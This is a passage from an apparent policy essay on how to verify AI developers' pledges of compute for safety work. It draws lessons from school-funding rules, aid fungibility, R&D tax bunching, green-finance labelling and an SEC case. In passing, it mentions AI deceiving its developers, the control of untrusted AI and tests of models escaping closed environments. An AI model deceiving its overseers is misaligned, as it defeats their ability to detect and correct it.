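Sorting the work by motive gives only a first estimate. The company's researchers might have done some of the other 5 units without a pledge, because they thought the work was important. Or customers might have paid for only 9 units of reliability work, with the company adding 3 more to reach its target, in which case the additional amount would be 8 units. The additional amount can also be negative. If the company's safety work would have grown to 25 units without the pledge, but managers stopped at 20 because that was the target, the pledge reduced safety work by 5 units.

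### Which safety work pays for itself

The table sorts safety work by how likely a company is to do it for other reasons. The ranking is a judgement, and it would differ somewhat for companies with different customers.

| Work | Who wants it, apart from safety researchers | Likely without a pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Regulators and the company's lawyers | Yes, up to the legal minimum |
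| Reliability | Nearly every customer | Yes |
| Preventing fraud and other abuse | The company, which loses money to it | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) | Businesses that put the model in front of the public | Mostly |
| Monitoring internal agents | The company, whose own systems they could damage | Mostly |
| Interpretability | Engineers looking for faults, and some customers | Partly |
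| Model organisms, and controlling AI that its developers can't trust | No near-term customer | Least likely |

Anthropic's leaders have said that some safety work attracts customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety and building models that appeal to large firms, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* reports that his sister Daniela, the company's president, has argued that "no one says 'we want a less safe product'". These remarks are evidence for a high baseline, at least for work that customers notice. But they also promote the company, which has a reason to exaggerate to investors how profitable safety is. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei had worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety.

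The optimists Mills describes point out that the law provides another motive, since companies could face civil or criminal liability if they fail to make their products safe. But liability works best when a court can connect a particular harm to a particular product, and a company that has caused a large enough catastrophe may not be able to pay for it. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company's prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors, but it illustrates which harms a company has to consider when it raises money.

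If companies favour research that sells, they will probably neglect research with no near-term customer. The paper count by Delaney, Guest and Williams fits this prediction: it found almost no papers on model organisms or on controlling untrusted AI. However, the count only covers papers up to mid-2024, and companies may have done such work without publishing it.

There is also evidence of safety measures that cost money. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use new models, so that safety measures could keep up. Delaying a release loses revenue, although releasing a dangerous model could cost more. Mowshowitz thinks that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the prospectus to sound as normal as possible. If so, someone who relied on the prospectus would attribute too much of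 Anthropic's safety work to commercial motives.

### Four ways to set a baseline

A checker can avoid guessing at motives by comparing what the company gives to safety with what it gave in the past, what its competitors give or what the law requires. Suppose the company that reported 20 units has 200 units of compute in total. The year before, it used 8 of its 100 units for safety, and the year before that, 4 of its 50. Similar companies without a pledge give safety 6 percent of their compute.

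| Baseline | Baseline amount | Additional amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year before the pledge | 8 | 12 |
| Trend, if safety compute had kept doubling | 16 | 4 |
| Companies without a pledge | 12 | 8 |
| Legal minimum | 3 | 17 |

**Spending before the pledge** is the easiest baseline to find, but a fast-growing company will exceed it even without giving safety a larger share of its budget. Gan reports, from Anthropic's accounts, that the company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in a year. If safety's share of that spending had stayed the same, spending on safety would have quadrupled too. A company can also lower this baseline by postponing projects until after the announcement. If the company in the table had held back a 3-unit project, its baseline would have been 5 instead of 8. Counting safety work more strictly before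 the pledge than after it has the same effect.

**A trend** allows for growth, but the result depends on which years the checker uses and what kind of curve they fit. If a company gave safety 4 units in the first year, 8 in the second and 20 in the third, a straight line predicts 12 for the third year, which makes the additional amount 8. Doubling predicts 16, which makes it 4. The company will prefer the straight line because it gives the larger additional amount.

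A pledge of fixed size can add less each year as a developer's computing fleet grows. Suppose OpenAI would have given superintelligence alignment 1 percent of its chips without any promise. By Epoch AI's estimates of its fleet, that would have been about 1,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17,400 at the end of 2025. If the promise was for a fifth of the 2023 stock every year, or about 20,600, it would have added 19,600 at the end of 2023 and 3,200 two years later. If the fleet tripled again in 2026, 1 percent of it would be more than twice the promised amount, and the promise would add nothing.

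**Companies without a pledge** face the same market and the same growth, so they are a better guide to what a company would have done anyway, but the result depends on which ones are chosen. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* describes a common belief in the AI safety community that Mistral, Meta and xAI do less for safety than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba do less still. A company that compared itself with those at the bottom of that list would look generous. Competitors may also increase their own safety work to keep up with the pledge, in which case the pledge has done more good than the comparison suggests.

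**The legal minimum** is the hardest baseline for a company to dispute and usually the least demanding. It is hard to express in compute, because laws tend to require tests and documents, not GPU-hours. Gan notes that even the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company can keep this baseline low by lobbying against stricter rules. It can also pledge to do something it expects the law to require soon, and take credit for doing it voluntarily.

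All four can miss one benefit of a pledge, which is that it can prevent cuts. Suppose a company has long given safety 10 percent of its compute and would have cut this to 6 percent during a rushed product launch, but didn't because of its pledge. The share is unchanged from the previous year, but 4 percentage points of it are additional. The best evidence would be an internal proposal to make the cut and a reply that cited the pledge.

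### A rule for American schools

The US government has dealt with this problem for decades in Title I, a programme that sends federal money to schools with many poor pupils. Suppose a school gets $1 million from its district and $200,000 from the programme. If the district then cuts its contribution to $800,000, the pupils are no better off and the district has $200,000 to spend elsewhere. To prevent this, the programme lets districts use its money only to supplement, not supplant, what state and local sources would provide "in the absence of such Federal funds", according to *Title I, Part A*, a guide for districts.

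Auditors could not observe what a district would have done without the federal money. They instead presumed that it had broken the rule if it spent the money on something another law already required, something it had paid for itself the year before, or something it was buying for other pupils with its own money. These presumptions correspond to three of the baselines above: the legal minimum, earlier spending and peers. A district could defend itself by showing that it would otherwise have dropped the service, for example with budget papers written before the federal money arrived.

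This made districts justify individual purchases. The U.S. Department of Education (2019) concluded that the requirement had become so burdensome that some districts "made ineffective spending choices". An after-school programme is clearly an extra, so it is easier to justify than a better maths teacher, which looks like something the district should have paid for anyway, even if the teacher would help the pupils more. A company that had to prove that each safety project was additional would have a similar reason to choose projects that looked unlike its ordinary business.

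The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 applied the test to budgets instead of purchases. A district must now show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each Title I school everything it would receive if it were not in the programme (WestEd, *Fact Sheet*). The Obama administration drafted regulations in 2016 on how to prove this but withdrew them before leaving office (TransACT, *USED Posts Title I Supplement not Supplant Guidance for Public Comment*). The final guidance, released in June 2019, was nonregulatory (Blad, 2019, *DeVos Releases ESSA Title I School Spending Guidance*).

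The newer test is much simpler. A district passes if it gives every school $9,000 per pupil before adding the federal money, and fails if it gives Title I schools only $8,500 while the others get $9,000. But it would also pass if it cut every school to $8,500 after federal funding rose. A separate "maintenance of effort" rule catches only cuts of more than 10 percent, and this cut is less than 6 percent.

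A developer could copy the budget test by giving every research team compute according to one formula and adding the pledged compute afterwards. If the formula is 50 H100-equivalents per researcher, a safety team of 40 people would get 2,000 from the ordinary budget, and only compute beyond that would count towards the pledge. An auditor could check this without judging individual projects. The test would be weaker for a developer than for a school district, because a district has many schools outside the programme to compare with and a developer may have only one safety team. The developer could claim, perhaps correctly, that safety researchers need less compute than others, and allocate them less per researcher.

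### What economists found about foreign aid

Donors to poor countries have the same worry. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1999) point out in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* that if a donor pays for a project the government would have undertaken anyway, the aid really finances something else. Economists call such aid fungible. Inspecting a new clinic won't show a donor whether the government would have built it without the aid.

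Estimates of how much government spending aid displaces vary widely. Devarajan and his co-authors found that aid to Sub-Saharan Africa may be partly fungible. Marć (2012), in *New Evidence on Fungibility at the Aggregate Level*, studied 91 developing countries from 1980 to 2009 and estimated that around 80 percent of aid replaced government spending in the short run. *The Impact of Aid on Total Government Expenditures*, a later paper, also found aid highly fungible in the short run but only partly so in the long run. A checker who measured additionality only in a pledge's first year might therefore get a result that doesn't hold in later years.

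Some apparent displacement comes from bad measurement. Suppose a government spends $50 million on schools, and a donor spends another $10 million directly on foreign advisers and training. The government's accounts still show $50 million, so a researcher who expects them to include the aid will conclude that the government cut its own spending by $10 million. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated this kind of aid from money that passes through the budget, and found that it displaced little or none of the recipients' own spending on education and health. The same mistake is possible with a developer that pays for safety research at universities, if a checker looks for the pledged money only in the company's own teams.

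Comparing places that got aid with places that didn't can also mislead. *Do donors get what they paid for?* examined a World Bank project to repair rural roads in Vietnam. A simple comparison of how much road each area repaired suggested that the project had added almost nothing, and that local money had gone elsewhere. But the project had not chosen its areas at random, and after better controls for this, the estimated amount of local money diverted was much smaller. Companies don't make pledges at random either. If those that already care most about safety are the most likely to make pledges, comparing them with their peers will make differences that existed before the pledge look like its effects.

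Displacement is not always harmful. AidData reports a study that found little evidence that the fungibility of aid harms development, since governments may spend the freed money on something equally useful. This argument is weaker for an AI developer. If new safety funding frees compute that the company would have used for safety anyway, the company will probably use that compute to serve customers or make models more capable.

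### Where the extra compute comes from

Even when safety compute is truly additional, the company has to take it from something else, at least in the short run. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and orders most of it years ahead, according to the passages of its prospectus that Gan cites. Gan's model compares two sources for the extra compute: customers and capability research. It rests on strong assumptions:

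- One lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. At first they get 45, 50 and 5 percent.
- Total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does.
- The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Halving the compute for capability research slows progress by about 30 percent at any given moment.
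- Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns.
- Without extra safety compute, the chance of losing control of AI during the 18 months is 75 percent. This is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, not a measurement.
- The danger ends when the period does, and rivals matter only because they limit how long the lab can wait.

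Each new capability arrives on its original date if the safety compute comes from customers. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability appears but also means the lab runs already risky models for longer. With the assumed numbers, the extra research time has the larger effect, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces risk 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would reduce risk more.

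Customers lose something either way, because slower research means they wait longer for better models. They may also wait for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Gan caps the total loss at 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received during the 18 months, and looks for the fixed division of compute that lowers risk most.

| Division of compute | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
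|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers give it up | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Capability research gives it up | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

The last row is best if customers cannot use the chips that capability research eventually frees. If they can use all of them, a delay hurts customers much more, and the middle row is best. The middle row becomes the better choice once customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the research has finished.

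The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. The developer then loses less by taking safety compute from research, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

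The probabilities in the table follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The distinction between the sources of safety compute is more useful for judging a pledge, because two companies could each add 10 percentage points of safety compute while only one slowed its capability research. The sources also differ in how hard they are to check. The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), lists what a regulator would have to observe under several rules. If safety compute is diverted from customers, the regulator needs to see how the lab classifies its compute and what safety research it publishes. If it comes from a pause in capability research, the regulator has to confirm that the research has stopped and that the freed chips are used for safety work.

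### If the work reduces risk, does the motive matter?

Someone could object that a developer's motives don't matter, because a model that refuses to help build a biological weapon protects people equally well whether its developer wanted to protect them or to win a contract with a bank. Commercial motives may even be more dependable than promises, because they remain when management changes. If half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute, as Gan assumes, then doubling a safety team's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Much of the progress would come from ordinary work, such as studying models already in use.

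The objection is right about risk, because someone who wants to know how safe a company's models are should count all 20 units in the first example, including the 15 it would have done anyway. But a company that makes a pledge is claiming credit for a change. It may hope to gain lighter regulation, easier recruitment or public trust, and people who offer these things for work it would have done anyway get nothing in return. The company can truthfully say that it did 20 units of safety work, but its pledge produced only 5 of them.

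The motive also affects which dangers a company works on. Customers notice when a model invents a legal citation or insults someone, and will pay to stop it. They are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well for them and deceives its developers, so a company that meets its pledge with work its customers already want may do almost nothing about that problem.

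## What research statistics and green investment teach about relabelling

A company that meets a safety pledge with work its customers already wanted may only have relabelled that work. Companies and governments have benefited for decades from how they label other kinds of spending. Companies can pay less tax if they spend enough on research, and they attract some investors if enough of their spending is green. Rich countries get credit towards their climate promises if they mark aid projects as climate-related. Critics have found or alleged relabelling in all three fields, and researchers have measured it where the records are good enough.

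### What counts as research

Most official statistics on research and development follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets standards for economic data. Tax authorities often use similar definitions to decide who gets tax relief for R&D, which gives companies a reason to describe ordinary work as research. Under the manual, an activity is R&D only if it meets all five of these criteria:

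- novel: it aims at findings that are new to the industry, so copying a competitor's product does not count
- creative: it pursues original ideas, which excludes routine changes
- uncertain: nobody can be sure at the start what it will achieve, or how much time and money it will take
- systematic: it has a plan, a budget, and records of what people did and found
- transferable or reproducible: someone else could use the results, even if the company keeps them secret

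People can still argue about what is novel or routine, so the manual also lists borderline cases. Testing a prototype is R&D until the prototype works, but building more copies to meet a commercial need is not, even if research staff build them. Routine tests never count, whoever runs them. The first three phases of clinical trials for a new drug count, but trials after approval count only if they lead to a further scientific advance. A company that builds the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, both to test the design and to sell electricity, can count only the extra cost of the experimental features.

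Software is harder to classify because programmers often improve a product and try out new ideas in the same code. A software project is R&D only if completing it requires a scientific or technological advance and the project aims to resolve an uncertainty of that kind. Inventing an encryption technique qualifies, but adding standard encryption to a website does not.

The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) applies the criteria for R&D to machine learning. Preparing data counts as R&D only if it is an integral part of an R&D project and serves no other business purpose. Evaluating a model may count, depending on what uncertainty it resolves. Monitoring and maintaining a released model normally don't count. The paper also describes British tax guidance under which tests count if their results feed back into development, but not if they only confirm that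 the product works.

Someone drafting a definition of safety research could adapt several of these rules.

| Frascati rule | Possible rule for safety research |
|---|---|
| Exclude routine tests, even if research staff run them | Exclude a standard set of tests that the company runs on every new model |
| Include a prototype until it works, and exclude further copies | Include the compute used to develop a safeguard classifier, and exclude the compute used to run it for customers |
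| Count only the extra cost of a plant that serves both research and customers | Count the safety team's own experiments on a commercial model, and exclude the cost of training it |
| Include trials after approval only if they lead to a further advance | Include monitoring of released models only if it leads to new research |

Two reviewers who disagree about what "novel" means can still agree on cases like these. The company should settle them before it starts measuring, because once it has the totals, it will know which rules would let it meet its target.

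The manual's requirement for records is just as useful, because it lets outsiders check a project's stated purpose. The OECD paper describes an Australian government example about an imaginary company that trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images. The company records its decisions, experiments and spending, and at the end of the year it uses these records to work out which activities qualify for tax relief. It asks whether an expert could have predicted the result and whether the work moved from a hypothesis to a conclusion. An AI developer could write a page before each large safety project, stating the question, why it matters for safety and how much compute the project needs. If the page didn't exist, or was written after the experiments, a checker would have good reason to leave the project out of the developer's safety total.

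Some companies say they can't draw such a line. Amazon does not report R&D separately in its accounts, and told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that any dividing line would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with its approach to innovation. But the OECD paper points out that Amazon's accounts mention R&D tax credits, so the company evidently draws some line for tax purposes. An AI developer could make Amazon's argument against separating safety from its other research, and a checker could reply that an imprecise line with written rules is better than none.

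### How Chinese firms reached a tax threshold

China's InnoCom programme gives firms a lower rate of corporate income tax if their R&D spending reaches a set percentage of sales. From 2008 the threshold was 6 percent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with up to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger ones. Firms also had to pass a special audit and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates. Those that qualified paid 15 percent tax instead of 25.

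Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million. If it reports 29 million yuan of R&D, it pays 25 million in tax. If it reports 30 million and meets the other conditions, it pays only 15 million. Reporting the extra million therefore saves it 10 million in tax, whether it hired more chemists or reclassified some travel expenses as R&D.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually large numbers of firms reported R&D spending, as a share of sales, at or just above the thresholds, a pattern economists call bunching. Small firms bunched only at 6 percent, medium firms only at 4 and large firms only at 3. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch before 2008, when they already paid low tax rates. They started to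 bunch at 3 percent after the government ended their special rates, which is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the pattern.

A firm can reach a threshold by relabelling other spending as R&D or by doing more research, so bunching alone doesn't show relabelling. To tell the two apart, Chen and colleagues used Chinese firms' accounts, which list R&D under administrative expenses, together with office equipment, business travel and administrative staff pay. If a firm relabels 8 million yuan of office costs as R&D, its reported R&D rises by 8 million and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

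The tax records showed such a fall. Among large firms, other administrative expenses dropped at the 3 percent threshold by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The drop was 1.3 percent of sales for medium firms and 1.4 percent for small firms. Sales did not jump at the thresholds, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had manipulated other costs. Firms would also have found it hard to invent expenses, because the tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms and their business partners.

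Chen and colleagues consider relabelling the most likely explanation for the drop, partly because tax officials and company executives described the practice to them. They acknowledge that some firms may instead have really moved money from administration to research, or started to record research they had previously overlooked.

To estimate the amount of relabelling, they built a model in which each firm weighs the tax cut against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They fitted it to the data on large firms, which do most of the R&D. In the model, relabelling makes up an average of 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating firms report. The share is below 4.3 percent for a tenth of the firms and above 42.3 percent for another tenth.

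The 24.2 percent is a share of all the R&D these firms reported, so relabelling must make up a larger share of the increase. Suppose a large firm reports R&D of 3 percent of its sales and relabelled 24.2 percent of that. Its real R&D is then 2.27 percent of sales. In the model, the programme raised the median firm's real R&D by 16.4 percent. If it had the same effect on this firm, the firm would otherwise have spent 1.95 percent. Its reported R&D therefore rose by 1.05 percentage points, of which 0.73, or about 70 percent, came from relabelling. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it shows that a company can have relabelled most of an increase even if most of its safety work is real. A checker should therefore look at the increase since a pledge as well as the total.

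The programme's design also affected how much firms relabelled. Chen and colleagues found that if relabelling is easy, a threshold can produce more real research for the money than a tax credit on every yuan of R&D. A threshold attracts fewer firms, so the authorities can audit each one more closely. But a lower threshold attracts firms with a stronger motive to relabel.

A pledge to spend a given percentage on safety is also a threshold. If a company promised 10 percent and reports 10.1 percent every year, a checker should look closely at the last projects it counted as safety. The figure doesn't prove relabelling, because a company that budgets to a target will also land close to it. A better test, which Chen and colleagues used, is to look for a neighbouring category that shrank.

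The checker should use amounts for this test rather than percentages, because percentages add up to 100 and some other share has to fall whenever safety's share rises. Suppose a company's compute doubles from 100 to 200 units in the year it makes its pledge. Safety grows from 6 units to 20, which is 8 more than if it had doubled along with the total. Product reliability stays at 8 units, which is 8 fewer than if it had doubled. The company may have decided to give reliability a smaller share, or it may have relabelled 8 units of reliability work as safety. Comparing the jobs listed under both categories before and after the pledge would show which happened.

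### The green share of capital spending

Investors who want to fund environmentally friendly companies need to know how green a company's spending is. The European Union's Taxonomy, a legal classification of economic activities, provides a standard way to calculate this. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the list, so both efficient and inefficient ways of making cement can be eligible. It is "aligned" only if it also contributes substantially to one of six environmental goals, does no significant harm to the others, and meets technical criteria and minimum social standards. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2021) requires large companies to report what share of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending is aligned.

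For capital spending, the calculation is:

green share = capital spending on aligned activities ÷ all capital spending

The rules reproduced in PwC's *Content of KPIs to be disclosed by non-financial undertakings* define the base as everything the company added to its tangible and intangible assets during the year, before depreciation. Some spending on activities that are not yet aligned can also count as green if it is part of a plan to bring them up to standard.

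The EU has recently made these rules much lighter. The Commission adopted a simplified version in July 2025, and it took effect on 28 January 2026. The new version cuts the number of data points by about 64 percent for non-financial companies and 89 percent for financial ones, according to WPK's *Sustainability delegated act on the Taxonomy Regulation in the Official Journal* (2026). A separate law, the Omnibus I Directive, came into force in March 2026. It limits mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, as Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains.

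Under the simplified rules, a company does not have to assess activities that together make up less than 10 percent of its capital spending. It still has to include them in the base, report them on a separate line and name the sectors they belong to. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026) explains that companies could otherwise raise their green share by leaving these activities out of the base, or hide deliberately harmful activities among them.

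For example, suppose a company spends €1 billion on new assets, including €300 million on wind farms that meet the criteria and €90 million on small projects that it doesn't assess. It reports a green share of 30 percent. If it could leave the €90 million out of the base, it would report 33 percent. Because the €90 million is on its own line, a reader can see that the true share is between 30 and 39 percent.

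An AI developer could report unclassified compute in the same way. But a 10 percent limit would be much too high for a company that had promised 10 percent of its compute to safety, because the unclassified amount could then be almost as large as the pledge. A limit of a tenth of the promised amount, here 1 percent of compute, would leave much less doubt about whether the company had kept its pledge.

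The Commission reports that capital spending on sustainable activities rose significantly between the first two years of reporting. The green share doesn't show whether companies made new green investments or got better at documenting what they already had.

### Shell's category for renewables

Companies can also design their own categories, and a broad one can make a small activity look large. In February 2023 the campaign group Global Witness asked the SEC to investigate how the oil company Shell reported its spending on renewable energy. Shell had put 12 percent of its 2021 capital spending under "Renewables and Energy Solutions". Global Witness (2023) calculated from Shell's figures that Shell had spent only 1.5 percent on developing renewables such as wind and solar.

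This was about $288 million of the $2.4 billion in the category, according to JD Supra. Global Witness got the lower figure by removing hydrogen, carbon capture and storage, and a business called integrated power. It said that a significant part of the category appeared to go towards marketing and trading natural gas and electricity made from it. Bloomberg Law's *Shell Accused of Greenwashing by Climate Group in SEC Claim* (2023) reported that Shell denied misleading investors.

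The complaint is a campaign group's accusation, not a regulator's finding. Shell could fairly reply that the category's name includes "energy solutions" as well as renewables. Some people would also count hydrogen and carbon capture as green, so 1.5 percent is a strict estimate, while 12 percent is a very loose one.

Targets have the same problem. Shell said in February 2021 that it aimed to spend $2 billion to $3 billion a year on renewables and energy solutions, Hart Energy reported. It spent $2.4 billion that year, which was within this range, but it could have met the target without building any wind turbines. An AI developer that pledged a sum to "safety and trusted deployment" could likewise spend nearly all of it on customer support for banks. Global Witness could make its calculation because Shell published some figures for the parts of the category. Critics could not make a similar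 calculation for a developer that published only a single safety total.

### Green bonds

Companies and governments sell green bonds to borrow money for environmental projects. The label can attract more investors and sometimes a slightly lower interest rate, so borrowers have a reason to apply it loosely. Most issuers follow the Green Bond Principles, a voluntary code published by the International Capital Market Association. These issuers describe in advance what kinds of project qualify and how they will choose them, and they track the money separately. They publish an allocation report every year until all the money is spent, listing the projects, the amount given to each and how much is left.

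Before an issuer sells a green bond, an outside reviewer usually gives an opinion on whether the planned projects deserve the label. After the sale, an outside auditor can check whether the money went to those projects. The Principles only recommend these reviews, but the EU's green bond label, available since December 2024, requires both. It also requires issuers to put at least 85 percent of the money into activities aligned with the Taxonomy.

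Suppose a railway company raises €500 million and spends €300 million on electric trains in the first year. Its allocation report would show €300 million for the trains and €200 million unspent, and an auditor could check these figures against the invoices. The report would not show whether the company would have bought the trains anyway.

An allocation report would have suited OpenAI's 2023 pledge, at least if the company meant a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI could have stated the total in GPU-hours and reported each year which projects had used it and how much remained. Readers would then have known by mid-2024 whether OpenAI had given safety researchers much of the compute or was leaving most of it until later.

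### Climate aid

In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries deal with climate change. Many of them use the OECD's Rio markers to work out how much of their aid counts towards that promise. A donor marks climate as a project's "principal" objective if the project would not exist without that objective, as a "significant" objective if it matters but is not the main reason for the project, or as not an objective. The OECD introduced the marker for adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change) in 2009.

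Donors mark their own projects as climate-related, and a higher total makes it easier to say they kept their promise. The markers also don't record how much of a project's budget is for climate. If a $100 million road includes $5 million of extra drainage for heavier rain, a donor that marks climate as a significant objective could report the whole $100 million, a fixed fraction such as $40 million, or only the $5 million, depending on its own counting rule.

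In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-evaluated all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation in 2012. They concluded that the lack of independent quality control made the data "almost entirely unreliable". For *Climate Adaptation Finance Fact or Fiction* (2021), the aid organisation CARE worked with local groups in six countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Vietnam, to assess whether projects there contributed to adaptation. It found the official figures "severely overstated".

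Reading thousands of project descriptions takes a long time, so other researchers trained an algorithm to do it and applied it to aid from 32 donors to 141 countries. One of them told Down To Earth, in *Mitigation finance primarily went to middle-income countries*, that donors had wrongly labelled projects as climate finance much more often than they had missed real ones. Careless mistakes would probably be more evenly balanced.

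The totals for each marker also suggest relabelling. Devex's *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects* reports that funding for projects in which climate was only a significant objective has grown tenfold since 2009, while funding for those in which it was the principal objective has tripled. Wood and Leng's *Assessing Australia’s allocation of climate adaptation aid* found that the share of Australian aid projects described as adaptation rose rapidly from 2019, although total aid did not increase.

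Donors passed their $100 billion climate-finance goal in 2022, two years late, with a total of $115.9 billion. *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reports an analysis finding that billions of dollars of reclassified aid helped them do so.

Some of the growth in aid marked as reducing emissions has explanations other than relabelling. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that relabelling accounts for much of the increase, but notes that donors may also have redesigned ordinary projects to take account of the climate. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* points out that donors now check more of their aid against the markers. They left $37.4 billion unchecked in 2009, but only $4.0 billion in 2021. One of the unchecked projects in 2009, for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda", would clearly have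 qualified. An AI developer's safety total could rise for the same reason in the first years after it starts to label its jobs properly.

Researchers could test the donors' labels only because the OECD publishes a description and a budget for each project. If each donor had published only its total, outsiders could not have found the roads and sanitation projects in it. The study that Devex describes also recommends that donors link to the documents for projects above a certain value. A developer could likewise list its largest safety projects, with a short description of each and the compute it used. Outsiders could then re-sort the list by their own definition, as Weikmans and colleagues did with the donors' projects. However, a description written to justify a label is weaker evidence than the original project plan, and a language model that reads only descriptions can misclassify a project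 because its description is well written.

### A percentage tested against internal records

Campaigners and researchers can usually use only what an organisation publishes, but a regulator can demand unpublished records too. From 2020 to 2022, the American fund manager Invesco told clients that between 70 and 94 percent of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", meaning that managers considered environmental, social and governance factors when they invested. The SEC (2024) found that a substantial part of these assets was in passive funds whose managers copied an index without considering these factors.

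Invesco made the claim in presentations to clients and fund boards, in bids for business and in its stewardship reports, according to Kramer Levin's *Advisory Firm Pays $17.5M Civil Penalty to Settle SEC Charges*. The company had no formal policy defining ESG integration. Simpson Thacher's *Invesco Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025) recounts that some senior staff in the group that ran these funds had pointed out the problem with the classification, but the company changed nothing. Invesco paid a $17.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. ESG News' *SEC Fines Invesco $17.5 Million for Misleading ESG Claims* quotes the SEC's acting enforcement director as saying that the company "saw commercial value" in claiming a high percentage.

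The SEC was able to act against Invesco without deciding exactly what ESG integration means, because passive funds would fail any reasonable definition. A checker can test a vague safety percentage the same way, by looking for large items that nobody could reasonably call safety. If a company says 20 percent of its compute goes to safety, and half of that compute turns out to serve ordinary customer traffic, the claim is false under any reasonable definition of safety.

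The internal objections also matter because they show that people in the company knew about the problem. Anyone investigating a developer's safety figures should ask for the messages in which staff discussed how to classify large projects, as well as the final spreadsheet.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The EU can put wind power on a list of green activities and be fairly confident about what the money buys. A list of safety activities would give much less assurance, because a safety experiment can also make a model more capable.

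Chen and colleagues' method of finding bunching also needs many companies. They had hundreds of thousands of tax returns a year, but there are only a few frontier developers, and each has made a different pledge or none. A checker therefore can't plot a distribution across developers and look for a bulge, but can follow one developer over several years.

Subtracting the Chinese study's 24.2 percent from a developer's safety figure would not reliably correct it, because the incentives differ. The Chinese firms could save a known amount of tax by relabelling and risked punishment if auditors caught them. A developer that exaggerates its safety spending gains something vaguer, such as a better reputation, and may risk very little. The relabelled share of its safety total could therefore be much higher or much lower than in the Chinese firms' tax returns.

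Another difference is that no supplier sends an invoice for the share of chips a developer gives to its own safety team. By contrast, a Chinese firm's suppliers reported what they had sold it, and a green bond's auditor can look at the bill for a train.

The Frascati criteria would also cause harm if a company applied them to everything it called safety, because they favour new work and keeping a model safe involves a lot of repetition. A test of whether a model can break out of a closed environment might be original research the first time and routine a year later, when a more capable model makes the test more important. The criteria therefore suit a pledge to fund safety research. A company that promised resources for safety in general should also count routine tests, on a separate line, so that it has no reason to drop them for more original work.

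## Auditing a company's own figures

A developer can adopt sensible rules for what counts as safety research and still publish a false total if its staff mislabel some jobs or leave them out of the records. The SEC caught Invesco by comparing the percentage it reported with its internal records. But an AI developer's auditor usually works by invitation and sees only what the company agrees to show.

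According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the compute on record went where the company says it did, and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see.

Whether hidden compute or mislabelled compute matters more depends on the promise. Suppose a company promised 10 percent of its compute to safety but gives it only 8 of 100 units. The company could appear to keep its promise by hiding 20 units of other work, since 8 is 10 percent of 80, or by relabelling 2 units as safety. Hiding 20 units means concealing buildings, power bills and rental contracts, while relabelling 2 takes a few edits to a database. An auditor checking a percentage pledge should therefore spend most of the time on labels. If the company promised a fixed number of chips, hidden compute doesn't affect the verdict. Hidden compute matters most for a limit on capabilities research, which is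 what Lifland has in mind, because a company could exceed the limit on hidden chips.

### The four steps of VCAD

In November 2026, Lifland proposed the audited compute reports mentioned earlier, calling them verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A week later, Dean and Larsen described how the reports could work.

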